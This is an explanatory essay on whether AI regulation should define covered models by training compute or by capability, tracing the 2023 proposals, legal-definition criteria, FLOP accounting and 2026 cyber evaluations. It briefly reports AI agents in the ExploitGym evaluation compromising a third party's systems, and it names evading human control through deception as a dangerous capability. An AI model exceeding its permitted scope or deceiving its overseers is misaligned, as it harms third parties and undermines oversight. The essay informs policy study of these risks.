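# The early case for defining regulated AI models by training compute rather than capability

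## Which models should a rule cover?

A compute threshold applies a law to any artificial intelligence (AI) model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The main alternative is a capability threshold, which applies the law based on what a model can do, usually as shown by tests. A government needs some threshold if it wants to require safety tests or a licence for only the most powerful models. In 2022 and 2023, a number of researchers and some of the companies that build such models argued for basing it on compute. A US executive order of October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act then did so, at least in part.

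On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pointed out that any law would need to define what it regulates, and asked Altman to propose a definition. Altman said he did not want to regulate small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a modest scale, but that systems above some threshold should need a licence. He said the easiest way to set the threshold, though he was not sure it was the best, would be by the amount of compute used to build a model. That amount would have to change over time, and would fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He would prefer that Congress name some capabilities and require a licence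 for any model that had them, an approach he described as "harder to do, but I think more accurate".

Ossoff asked which ones. Altman offered to send the senator's office a more thoughtful answer later, but Ossoff told him to give his opinion anyway, since his answer would not be law. Altman gave two examples. One was a model that can persuade or manipulate people, or influence what they do and believe. The other was a model that could help create novel biological agents.

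Neither example would work as statutory text. Every chatbot influences somebody's beliefs a little, so a law based on the first would need to specify how much influence counts, how to measure it and who runs the test. The second is narrower, but it doesn't specify how much help counts or whether the person receiving it is a biologist or a teenager.

Altman chose a capability threshold deliberately. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records him proposing in his opening statement that the government license models "above a threshold of capabilities", and Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, used nearly the same words. Within a week, OpenAI brought compute back as an alternative. Its *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, called for international inspection of any effort above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold".

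In his June replies to senators' written questions, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) listed "precisely how to define such models" among the matters still open. He also described how OpenAI chose which of its own models should get the strictest review before release. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, often because their training had used far more compute. Models with technical features comparable to those already on the market did not go to the board. So although Altman wanted the law to sort models by capability, his company sorted its own partly by inputs such as training compute. It is hard to see how else OpenAI could have started, since someone has to choose which models get the hardest tests before any tests are run.

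In Hendrix's transcript, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to write rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", with the strictest rules for the uses that put people most at risk. She wanted neither a compute threshold nor a capability threshold. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that rules for particular uses would be enough. She said the tool that writes a funny joke can also produce material for a fraud. Her objection has force because the models people were worried about were not limited to a particular use.

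### Foundation models, training and FLOP

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines a foundation model in the standard way, as a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A large language model qualifies because it can answer questions, translate and write computer code, but a system that only generates music does not. The white paper reserves the term "frontier AI" for foundation models capable enough that they could pose severe risks to public safety, though some of its authors would have preferred to apply the term to any advance beyond the best existing models, whether or not it is dangerous.

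A model of this sort is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. To train a language model, the developer's computers process a stretch of text, predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They then repeat this with more text. The result is a file of numbers that the developer can run, rent out or give away.

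Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals is one such operation. *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021), a series of online posts about computing power and the future of AI, describes compute used as a count of operations. This total is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise, because operations per second is usually abbreviated as FLOPS.

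*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-3, puts the model's training compute at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations (FLOP), based on about six operations per parameter for each token of text, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need ten years to complete them. The smallest model in the paper was trained on just as much text but had only 125 million parameters, so it took about 1,400 times less compute. A law that defined its scope as "language models" would treat the two alike.

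OpenAI did not publish a training compute figure for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about sixty times as much as GPT-3 used. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of such estimates, gives a similar figure of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but marks it as low in precision. Epoch's researchers did not have Anthropic's own count, so they inferred the model's compute from its capability, as measured by its scores on standard tests.

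The white paper gave 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, as an example of a possible threshold. The first model that Epoch AI puts above that level is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. In mid-2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models whose developers disclose little may well have used more compute, given that the amount used to train leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020.

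### Six tests for a legal definition

Whether 10^26 FLOP is a good way to define which models need rules is partly a legal question, and the 2023 authors took their checklist for it from Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019). That paper argues that laws should not use the term "AI" to set their scope, because no definition of it is good enough. To support this argument, Schuett collected the requirements for legal definitions in the European Union and the United States.

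A definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no rule, because a law should not burden people more than its purpose requires. Nor may it be under-inclusive, missing cases that do need a rule, or the law will not achieve its purpose. It must be precise enough that people can tell clearly whether a given case falls inside it, and it must be understandable, at least in principle, to non-experts. Schuett traced precision and understandability to the principle that people must be able to find out what the law demands of them. A definition should also be practicable, so that someone with ordinary information can apply it with little effort, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. Schuett classed these last two criteria as good legislative practice. Anderljung and colleagues, including Schuett, adopted all six criteria.

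By these criteria, a compute threshold looks precise, practicable and reasonably understandable, but it will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and a fixed number becomes outdated as more efficient algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute. A capability threshold is based directly on what makes a model dangerous and should stay relevant longer, but it is hard to word precisely and hard to apply, since somebody has to test for the capability.

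Schuett rated definitions by capability more favorably, judging them precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and failing them only on over- and under-inclusiveness. The difference lies in his examples, such as the ability to move physical objects, which a machine either has or lacks, or to make a decision without a human involved. He noted that an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move objects but only the robot is much of a hazard, so such a definition covers too much, though it is easy to apply. A capability like "could help create novel biological agents" is different because it comes in degrees and shows up only under the right questioning. Schuett reached a similar view when he considered the most advanced systems. He doubted that anyone could define general intelligence, the capability that would matter most there, without being hopelessly vague.

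His categories do not include compute. The closest is technical approach, meaning how a developer makes a system, and his ratings for it are close to those one would give compute. He rated definitions based on technical approach as precise, understandable and practicable, but said they failed on both kinds of inclusiveness. He called their flexibility unknown because nobody could say whether today's methods would remain in use.

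No category in his scheme passed every test. He proposed combining elements, as in a law on facial recognition systems (a use) that police forces operate and that rely on a particular learning method (an approach). The compute thresholds proposed in 2023 also combine elements. A rule for "foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP" contains a number and a vaguer description. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that "broad data" and a "wide range" of tasks may be too loose for a regulator to use, and that none of the definitions they had considered was fully satisfying.

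### From governing chips to defining models

The idea of regulating AI through compute is older than the idea of using compute to define regulated models. An early record of it is *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a list of research topics compiled in June 2021 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The entry on compute explains why hardware appealed to people who wanted some control over AI. Powerful AI systems would probably need huge amounts of it. Chips are also easier to track than talent, ideas or data, because they take up space and draw power, and very few companies can make the best ones.

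The entry also describes a then-unpublished proposal by Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Avin suggested that actors with access to more compute should face more rules, controls and checks. Those with a great deal of compute would have to tell a regulator what they were using it for. Lying would be illegal, and the regulator could make spot checks. Anderljung and Carlier also asked whether companies that rent out computing power should identify their customers, as banks do. But they wrote that governing compute would not be enough if small amounts of it could do a lot of harm.

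Heim's four-part series followed later in 2021, with one part on compute governance that built on the GovAI list. Heim, an electrical engineer by training, thought compute was easier to quantify than the other ingredients of AI progress. He also reported that people in the field seemed to agree more about what to do with compute than about most other things. He described their shared aim as restricting less cautious actors' access to compute.

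In October 2022 the US Commerce Department, for reasons of its own, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had been recommending such controls sixteen months earlier. Anderljung and Carlier discussed the idea at the time, and worried that the US government would find it hard to use the controls sparingly and that heavy use would push China to build its own chip industry. The 2022 rule defined the restricted chips chiefly by how fast they calculate and exchange data with other chips.

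A compute threshold for models applies to the total compute used to train each one. Export controls and Avin's scale also rely on compute, but export controls decide who may buy chips, and Avin's scale attaches duties to whoever has access to a lot of them. Both apply regardless of which model is trained, or whether any is. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates that the largest AI data center operating in December 2025 could complete over twenty such runs every month. On Avin's scale, its operator would have heavy duties from the day it opened, even if it only ran weather forecasts. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP per model, the operator could train twenty GPT-4s in a month and have no duties for any of them, while a single run using the same month's compute would be well over the threshold. Developers would be treated the same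 whether they owned or rented their chips, and whether they used fast chips or slower ones for longer, because the threshold counts only total compute.

The change of purpose also calls for stronger evidence. To justify controlling chips, it is enough that nobody can build very powerful AI without a lot of them. Defining the regulated models by compute is justified only if most models that need rules fall above the compute threshold and most of the others below it. Compute then serves as an easily measured proxy for something hard to measure, and the size and scarcity of data centers are no evidence that it is a good one.

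In 2022 and 2023, researchers and developers made five main claims in favor of defining regulated models by training compute. A developer knows before training begins how much compute a model will take. Compute can be counted in a unit that means the same for every developer. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A training run large enough to matter is hard to hide. Checking a developer's compute figure is much easier than testing what the model can do. The claim about capability matters most, because a measure that is easy to know, count and verify is still useless in a law if it leads the law to cover the wrong models.

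## Deciding before a model is trained

Knowing a model's training compute in advance matters only if the rules apply before the model is finished. If a law covered only products on sale, regulators could wait for the finished product and test it, as drug regulators do. So Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating development before they defined a regulated model. Their white paper came out in July 2023, and the version they had revised by November sets out the timing argument in an appendix on legal definitions.

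### Why rules might begin during development

The white paper discusses two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would let a company offer a finished model widely once it had shown that the model met safety standards. A company would need a development licence to build the model at all. Anderljung and colleagues thought deployment licences might not be enough if models could cause large-scale harm, because thieves can steal a model, or insiders leak it, before its release. Developers also give models to paid testers and their own staff before releasing them. A company may never release a model if it wants the inventions the model produces more than the income from renting it out.

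Theft is a serious worry because a model is a file that can be copied. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so anyone who copied the file avoided the main expense. The white paper's example of a leak is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta let researchers apply for access to the model's parameters, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The leak shows how little time a regulator would have to react to a theft, although it happened after Meta had begun sharing LLaMA and was not a theft from inside a laboratory.

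A development licence could require a company to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Duties like these have to start early, because security measures that a company adopts on the day of release don't protect the model during the months of training and testing.

Few industries work this way, but the white paper cites two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, even for testing. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. It is clear what both rules cover, because people can recognize an aircraft and the pathogens are on a list. A planned AI model is only a budget, a collection of text and some code, so nobody can examine it for danger.

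If a company needs permission to train a model, it has to know before training whether the rule covers that model. Lawyers call a definition that allows this *ex ante*. A model's capabilities can be observed only *ex post*, once the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that a definition could refer to the planned data, algorithms and compute instead of the finished model's features.

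Developers also choose their data and algorithms before training, but compute has the advantage of being a single number. A rule for models trained with "a more powerful algorithm" would need a way to rank algorithms, and a rule based on data would need a list of dangerous subjects. Anderljung and colleagues described a compute threshold as simple, objective and possible to determine in advance. They added that it would mostly affect companies that could afford to comply, since training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone.

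They presented the whole argument as conditional. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI activities, and no broadly capable model of 2023 seemed to them dangerous enough to qualify. Someone who thinks safety rules can wait until a model is released has little reason to care whether a definition can be applied before training.

### How firmly a developer knows its compute

A footnote in the white paper qualifies the claim. Developers know only the plan for a training run in advance, and the final number of operations is certain only when the run ends. Anderljung and colleagues replied that developers plan their compute carefully, for technical and financial reasons. That is plausible for a $100 million run, which uses thousands of chips for months.

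The gap between planned and actual compute also looks manageable. A developer that plans to use 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 10 percent below a threshold of 10^26, will cross the threshold if it extends the run by an eighth. But its machines work at a fairly steady rate, so it can predict when it will cross and apply for a licence first. Developers get no such warning of capabilities, since some may appear abruptly as models grow.

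A harder problem is that companies now keep training a model after they have a version they could release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes how the company prepared its model Astra for release while it held back large reinforcement learning runs for future versions. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it toward whatever scored well.) Such a company knows the compute budget for its next run, but the model's total depends on how many more runs the company decides to do. A rule that applies before training can still work if the developer checks the model's total against the threshold before every run, but the law then has to specify which runs to add together.

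The US executive order of October 2023 made use of the fact that training compute can be estimated in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the order as requiring companies to notify the government before developing a model that exceeded 10^26 operations. A test result could not trigger that duty, because there would be no model to test yet. The paper lists early forecasting among the strengths of training compute, but it calls compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and rates capability a better one, so it recommends using compute only as a first filter.

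### Definitions based on capability

The white paper defines frontier AI by capability, as foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because many of the duties they proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a model had such capabilities.

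This definition has the advantage of tying the rules to their purpose, but it requires someone to estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules apply. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that this might be difficult, and wrote elsewhere in the paper that no rigorous method existed for doing it in advance. A company reading the definition in 2023 would have understood what worried the government but not known whether to apply for a licence.

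Another option was for an expert regulator to keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as knowledge improved. Developers would then know which capabilities counted, but they would still have to guess whether a planned model would have any of them. Anderljung and colleagues also saw a risk of "regulatory creep", in which officials define dangerous capabilities more and more broadly until the rules overburden developers.

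Legislators could restrain the regulator by naming the factors it must consider. One might be the severity of the risk, judged by the scale and probability of the harm a model would add to what people could do without it. Severity could be rated on a scale like the one in the UK government's National Risk Register. Anderljung and colleagues expected such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". Requiring them would also make it harder to decide before training, because the developer would have to predict both a capability and the damage it would do. An agency with the power to lower a compute threshold could also extend its reach over time. But everyone can see a number change, whereas a broader reading of "offensive cyber capability" can go unnoticed for years.

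A third proposal would set the line at the most capable broad model that tests had shown not to be dangerous. If that model is safe, any model that developers expect to perform worse should be safe too, so the rules need to apply only to models expected to perform better. The line would move up as regulators cleared more capable models, so fewer models would be regulated unnecessarily.

The word "expected" makes this proposal difficult to apply. Suppose that model A has passed its tests, and a developer plans a model B with half the compute and less data but a new training algorithm. B looks weaker on compute and data, which are easy to compare, but it may turn out stronger if the algorithm is good enough. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that merely differing from A might be enough to make B risky, unless the regulator could tell trivial differences from important ones. To do that, the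 regulator would need details of the training method that companies guard closely and outsiders would find hard to interpret.

Other definitions of the period also compared new models with existing ones. The white paper quotes a definition by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which covers models that are close to or above the average capability of the leading ones and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of capabilities. The UK government first defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues noted that a later version dropped the word "today's", so that the frontier would move as models improved. A developer can't tell from either definition, before training, whether its model will qualify. If the frontier moves, a dangerous model also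 falls outside the definition once it no longer matches the leading models, even though it is as dangerous as before.

Some contributors to the white paper wanted to leave danger out of the definition, so they needed another way to identify an advance. The paper suggests covering models that take more compute to train than any system already deployed. Nobody would need to estimate a model's dangers to decide whether the rule applied.

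A developer can apply a threshold set by the largest deployed system before training, but only if it knows how much compute its rivals used. In 2023, GPT-4's competitors would have had only outside estimates of its training compute. The threshold also rises whenever somebody deploys a larger system. GPT-4 would have set it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 would later have raised it to about 5 × 10^26. A company could then have trained a model with twenty times GPT-4's compute without being regulated. A fixed threshold has to be lowered as algorithms improve, but it keeps covering the models it covered at the start.

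### What capability tests could establish in 2023

Compute was appealing in 2023 partly because the tests needed for a capability threshold were poor. Developers had many standard tests, but most measured general ability. Evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities, those that could cause severe harm, mostly meant naming an undesirable behavior and asking experts to try to elicit it however they could.

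Experts could confirm that a model had a capability by getting the model to demonstrate it, but if they failed, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the capability or they hadn't found the right approach. Users kept finding approaches that developers had missed, such as asking a language model to reason step by step, which improved its answers considerably. Companies could also add to a model's abilities after release by training it further on specialized material or connecting it to tools such as a search engine.

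Anderljung and colleagues listed the qualities that evaluations still needed. Testers should be able to apply the same evaluation to different models, at low cost, safely and with little reliance on personal judgment. The result should also be strong evidence that a model has the dangerous capability. These gaps seem to explain why a legislature in 2023 could not write "models that fail the test" into a statute, since there was no agreed test to name.

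### What they can establish now

That has changed a great deal, at least in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's internal safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

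The evidence came from testing the model itself, and a working attack is much harder to dispute than an expert's impression of a chat transcript. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a software component called V8. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened web browser. It built an attack that, when someone opened a file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

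Outside evaluators now compare models as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a test of finding unknown flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so the test could still measure further improvement.

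The UK government's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a test network that imitates one at a company doing sensitive commercial research. In most such exercises, the designers plant a weakness for the attacker to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says that Zero Energy had no planted route and that its design had gone through a security review. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12.

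Those results meet several of the 2023 requirements. The institute gave three models the same task in a simulated network where they could do no damage, and success did not depend on a judge's opinion. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Capability tests still take a long time to build. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. The test was solved the first time the institute used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. A statute that named Zero Energy as its capability threshold would have correctly identified the two Astra models, but a regulator could not have used the test to measure how much more dangerous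 the next model was.

Failing a test is still much weaker evidence about a model than passing one. The institute described its own findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", which applies even more to a model that fails. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished the job. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that a cheap harness, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, then closed the gap. A regulator who had exempted the other models based on the first results would soon have been wrong about what they could do, even though no one had retrained them.

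A legal definition needs a reliable way to rule models out, because many developers will want a regulator to confirm that the rules do not apply to them. A regulator can do this at once for a model that is plainly below a compute threshold, although such a model could still be harmful. Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions so that small companies and academics would not have to wonder whether they were covered.

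Better evaluations have weakened the general case for using compute, because capability thresholds are now much less vague than they were in 2023. But all of these tests require an existing model, so they barely affect the argument about timing.

### Whether anyone can forecast capabilities from a training plan

The timing argument would fail if developers could reliably forecast a model's capabilities from its planned data, algorithms and compute. Capability could then also be used to classify models before training, and it would be a better measure than compute. Anderljung and colleagues hoped for such forecasts and suggested that, as evaluation results accumulated, researchers might find scaling laws for dangerous capabilities, which are measured relationships between a capability and the inputs of training. They also recommended that developers first train small versions of a planned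 model and extrapolate from those.

In 2023, developers could use such extrapolation to predict accurately only a model's average error on its training task, such as guessing the next word. That error was an unreliable guide to the model's performance on any particular task, which is what a regulator cares about.

Human forecasters had not done well either. The white paper cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compared forecasts with results and found that progress on standard tests came significantly faster than forecasters had expected. It also cites results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where successive models beat the predictions.

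The same thing happened with Zero Energy. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that no model had been expected to beat the test until 2027, according to Geo News. One missed date is weak evidence, and it concerns the pace of the whole field rather than what a given training plan will produce. Still, the people surprised were specialists who had tested the leading models since April and had built the network to be hard for those models.

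OpenAI did better with its own model. It announced that Astra might reach the Critical level before it had the evidence to place it there, and later tests confirmed this. A company that can follow a model's progress from the inside evidently can foresee some dangers. But a statement that a model "might reach" a level is not a forecast that a regulator could rely on, and a rule that depended on developers' own expectations would reward them for stating low ones. It is hard to show that a company was dishonest when it wrongly predicted that its model would be harmless, but easy to see the discrepancy if it predicted 9 × 10^25 FLOP and used three times as much.

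### Dangerous models before release

The first step of the 2023 argument, that rules may need to apply during development, rested largely on things that might happen. Astra is an actual case, because on 1 September 2026 OpenAI had not yet released the model but believed it could attack many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. A law whose duties began at release would have required nothing of OpenAI at that point, whether it defined the covered models by compute or by capability.

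Harm had also occurred outside ordinary public use. Earlier in the year, AI agents working through a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym had compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models online. Astra was not involved. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The incident is an argument for rules on testing as well as release, because a law that required only thorough testing before release would have encouraged the activity that led to the harm.

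In response, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August, after adding new security requirements. Its policy now requires stronger safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level.

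A capability threshold can therefore apply before release, and more easily than the 2023 argument suggested. The developer can test its model during training and add protections if the results show they are needed, so it does not have to know at the start what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves proposed something similar in a footnote. Developers commonly save copies of a model partway through training, and a regulator could require them to test those copies for dangerous capabilities.

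Interim tests don't cover the first part of training, though, so a company that discovers halfway through that it needs better security will have trained without it until then. The tests also take a lot of expert time, so a law could not require them of every student who trains a language model. It would have to specify at the outset, before there are any test results, which developers must run them.

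## How training compute is counted

A law that has to identify the developers it covers before anyone has tested a model needs a quantity that every developer can calculate in the same way. An early argument that compute is such a quantity came from competition law. In *Compute and Antitrust*, published on Verfassungsblog in August 2022, Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua urged competition authorities to pay more attention to the companies that make AI chips and rent out computing power. One reason they gave was that an authority that suspects a company of dominating a market has to measure what the company controls, and they considered compute "more legible and quantifiable" than the other main ingredients of AI, talent and data.

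An authority can count a company's researchers, but this is a poor measure of their talent, because ten people who have trained a large model before may be worth more than a hundred who have not. Even with a better measure, the authority would struggle to act on it. Belfield and Hua pointed out that staff might leave if an authority moved them to a competitor.

Data is hard to measure because its value depends on more than its length. A trillion words of textbooks can differ in value from a trillion words of advertising, and value also depends on how unusual and recent the data is and what uses people have consented to. In a later version of the argument, also called *Compute and Antitrust*, Belfield (2023) asked how much data, and of what kind, would make a company dominant, and expected any answer to be complex and possibly imprecise.

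Compute suits a competition authority because it consists of chips in large buildings, but a compute threshold for models requires a count of operations, which nobody can observe after training. Anyone with a finished model's file can count its parameters, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the model was trained on. Somebody therefore has to reconstruct the total from records or, before training, estimate it from plans. *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a note Guillem Bas wrote in late 2023 for the EU's AI Act negotiations, describes how to do this from the model's design or from the hardware.

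### Calculating from the design

A model's design determines how many operations the computer performs for each token, so a developer can multiply that number by the number of tokens. For large language models the result is usually close to a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer of the model and adds the product to a running total. Those two operations are the parameter's share of the "forward pass". The computer then works backward through the model to find how to reduce the error in the prediction. This "backward pass" takes four operations per parameter. One multiplication and one addition find how the error would change if the parameter changed, and another multiplication and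 addition carry the error back to the previous layer. OpenAI multiplied the resulting six operations by GPT-3's number of parameters and training tokens to get about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The tokens in the formula are those the model processes, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an unnamed model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens. Other examples show why the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to compute. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23. The Commission likes compute partly because it combines size and data in one number, so a law doesn't need a separate threshold for each.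 However, the count includes only the quantity of data and not its quality, which Belfield and Hua had found hard to measure.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for any one token, counting all of them overstates its compute twentyfold. The formula also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the others in a passage, which is usually small but grows with the length of the passage. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a 2025 report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists complex designs among the difficulties of counting and discusses the need for standard methods.

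### Calculating from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and counts what the machines did:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed they achieve, which Bas put at 30 to 40 percent.

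Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about the same as NVIDIA's H100. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than the outside estimates for GPT-4. The same chips would take about 289 days to reach 10^26.

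Utilization is the least certain figure in this calculation because outsiders usually have to assume it. The European Commission estimated the compute of an image generator whose developer had reported 200,000 chip-hours of training. It assumed 50 percent utilization and got about 10^23 FLOP, the level it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. At 40 percent, the top of Bas's range, the estimate would have been about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below that level. Developers can measure utilization from their own logs instead of assuming it.

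Bas also considered what an outside auditor would need to use each method. The design method requires the model's architecture and how much data passed through it, which the developer knows but may not want to reveal. The hardware method requires the number and type of chips, the training time and the utilization, which the auditor can look for in plans, budgets and logs. Bas suggested comparing these figures with the size of the model and its dataset, because a developer that falsified one set of records would have to falsify the other to match.

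### Which operations belong in the total

Both formulas depend on a decision about which work counts as training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) noted that there was no standard method. They thought the details were not critical, because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold difference between methods equals only six months of growth. This may reassure a government that is choosing a threshold, but if the threshold falls between the two counts for a developer's model, the developer would have duties only under the method that gives the higher count.

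They did think it mattered whether the total included post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run (pre-training), and they recommended leaving it out. Scaling laws describe how performance depends on pre-training compute, so there was no comparable evidence for a total that included post-training. Fine-tuning also added little, usually about 1 percent of pre-training compute. The highest figure they knew of was 14 percent, apart from a small robotics model at about 200 percent. Many companies also fine-tune the same model again and again, so somebody would have to recount the total for every version.

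Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they wanted capability tests to detect the improvement. Their argument that post-training uses too little compute to count looks weaker now. A rule that covered only pre-training would ignore large reinforcement learning runs, such as OpenAI's for future versions of Astra, however much compute they used.

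Reinforcement learning also complicates the count. The model first writes many attempts at a task using only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter for each token. The developer then adjusts the model using some of those attempts, which takes six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 1 trillion of them. The writing takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the learning 6 × 10^23. If only the learning counts as training, the total leaves out more than three quarters of the compute. Synthetic data, which a model generates for training, raises the same question of whether to count the compute used to generate it, especially if the developer discards most of it.

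Whether abandoned runs count also depends on the definition of training compute. A developer may train a model for a month, find a fault in the data and start again. The hardware logs include that month, although it contributed nothing to the final model. A successful run also includes work that could be counted or left out. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they recalculate all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token, while the design formula gives six.

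Chips can also calculate with shorter numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The design formula gives the same total for both, but an auditor using the hardware formula has to enter the peak speed for the format the developer actually used, or the result will be off by a factor of about two. If less precise operations counted for less, a developer could report a smaller total for the same model just by changing the format. Heim and Koessler prefer the term "operations" to FLOP, in case developers switch to whole-number arithmetic.

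A model's training compute can grow after its first developer has finished training it. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company trains it further with 3 × 10^24. Neither company has used 10^25 FLOP, but the model has been trained with 1.1 × 10^25. A law with a threshold of 10^25 has to specify whether the first company's compute counts toward the second company's total.

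### Creative accounting

A developer that wants to avoid regulation can use any of these ambiguities to report a smaller number. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist warned about this in 2023, after their two think tanks held workshops that summer with researchers and industry staff on defining frontier AI. They considered compute relatively straightforward to define and measure, but wrote that strict rules based on it would give developers a strong incentive to find creative ways of accounting for it. They compared this to the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which leads many people and businesses to split large transactions into smaller ones.

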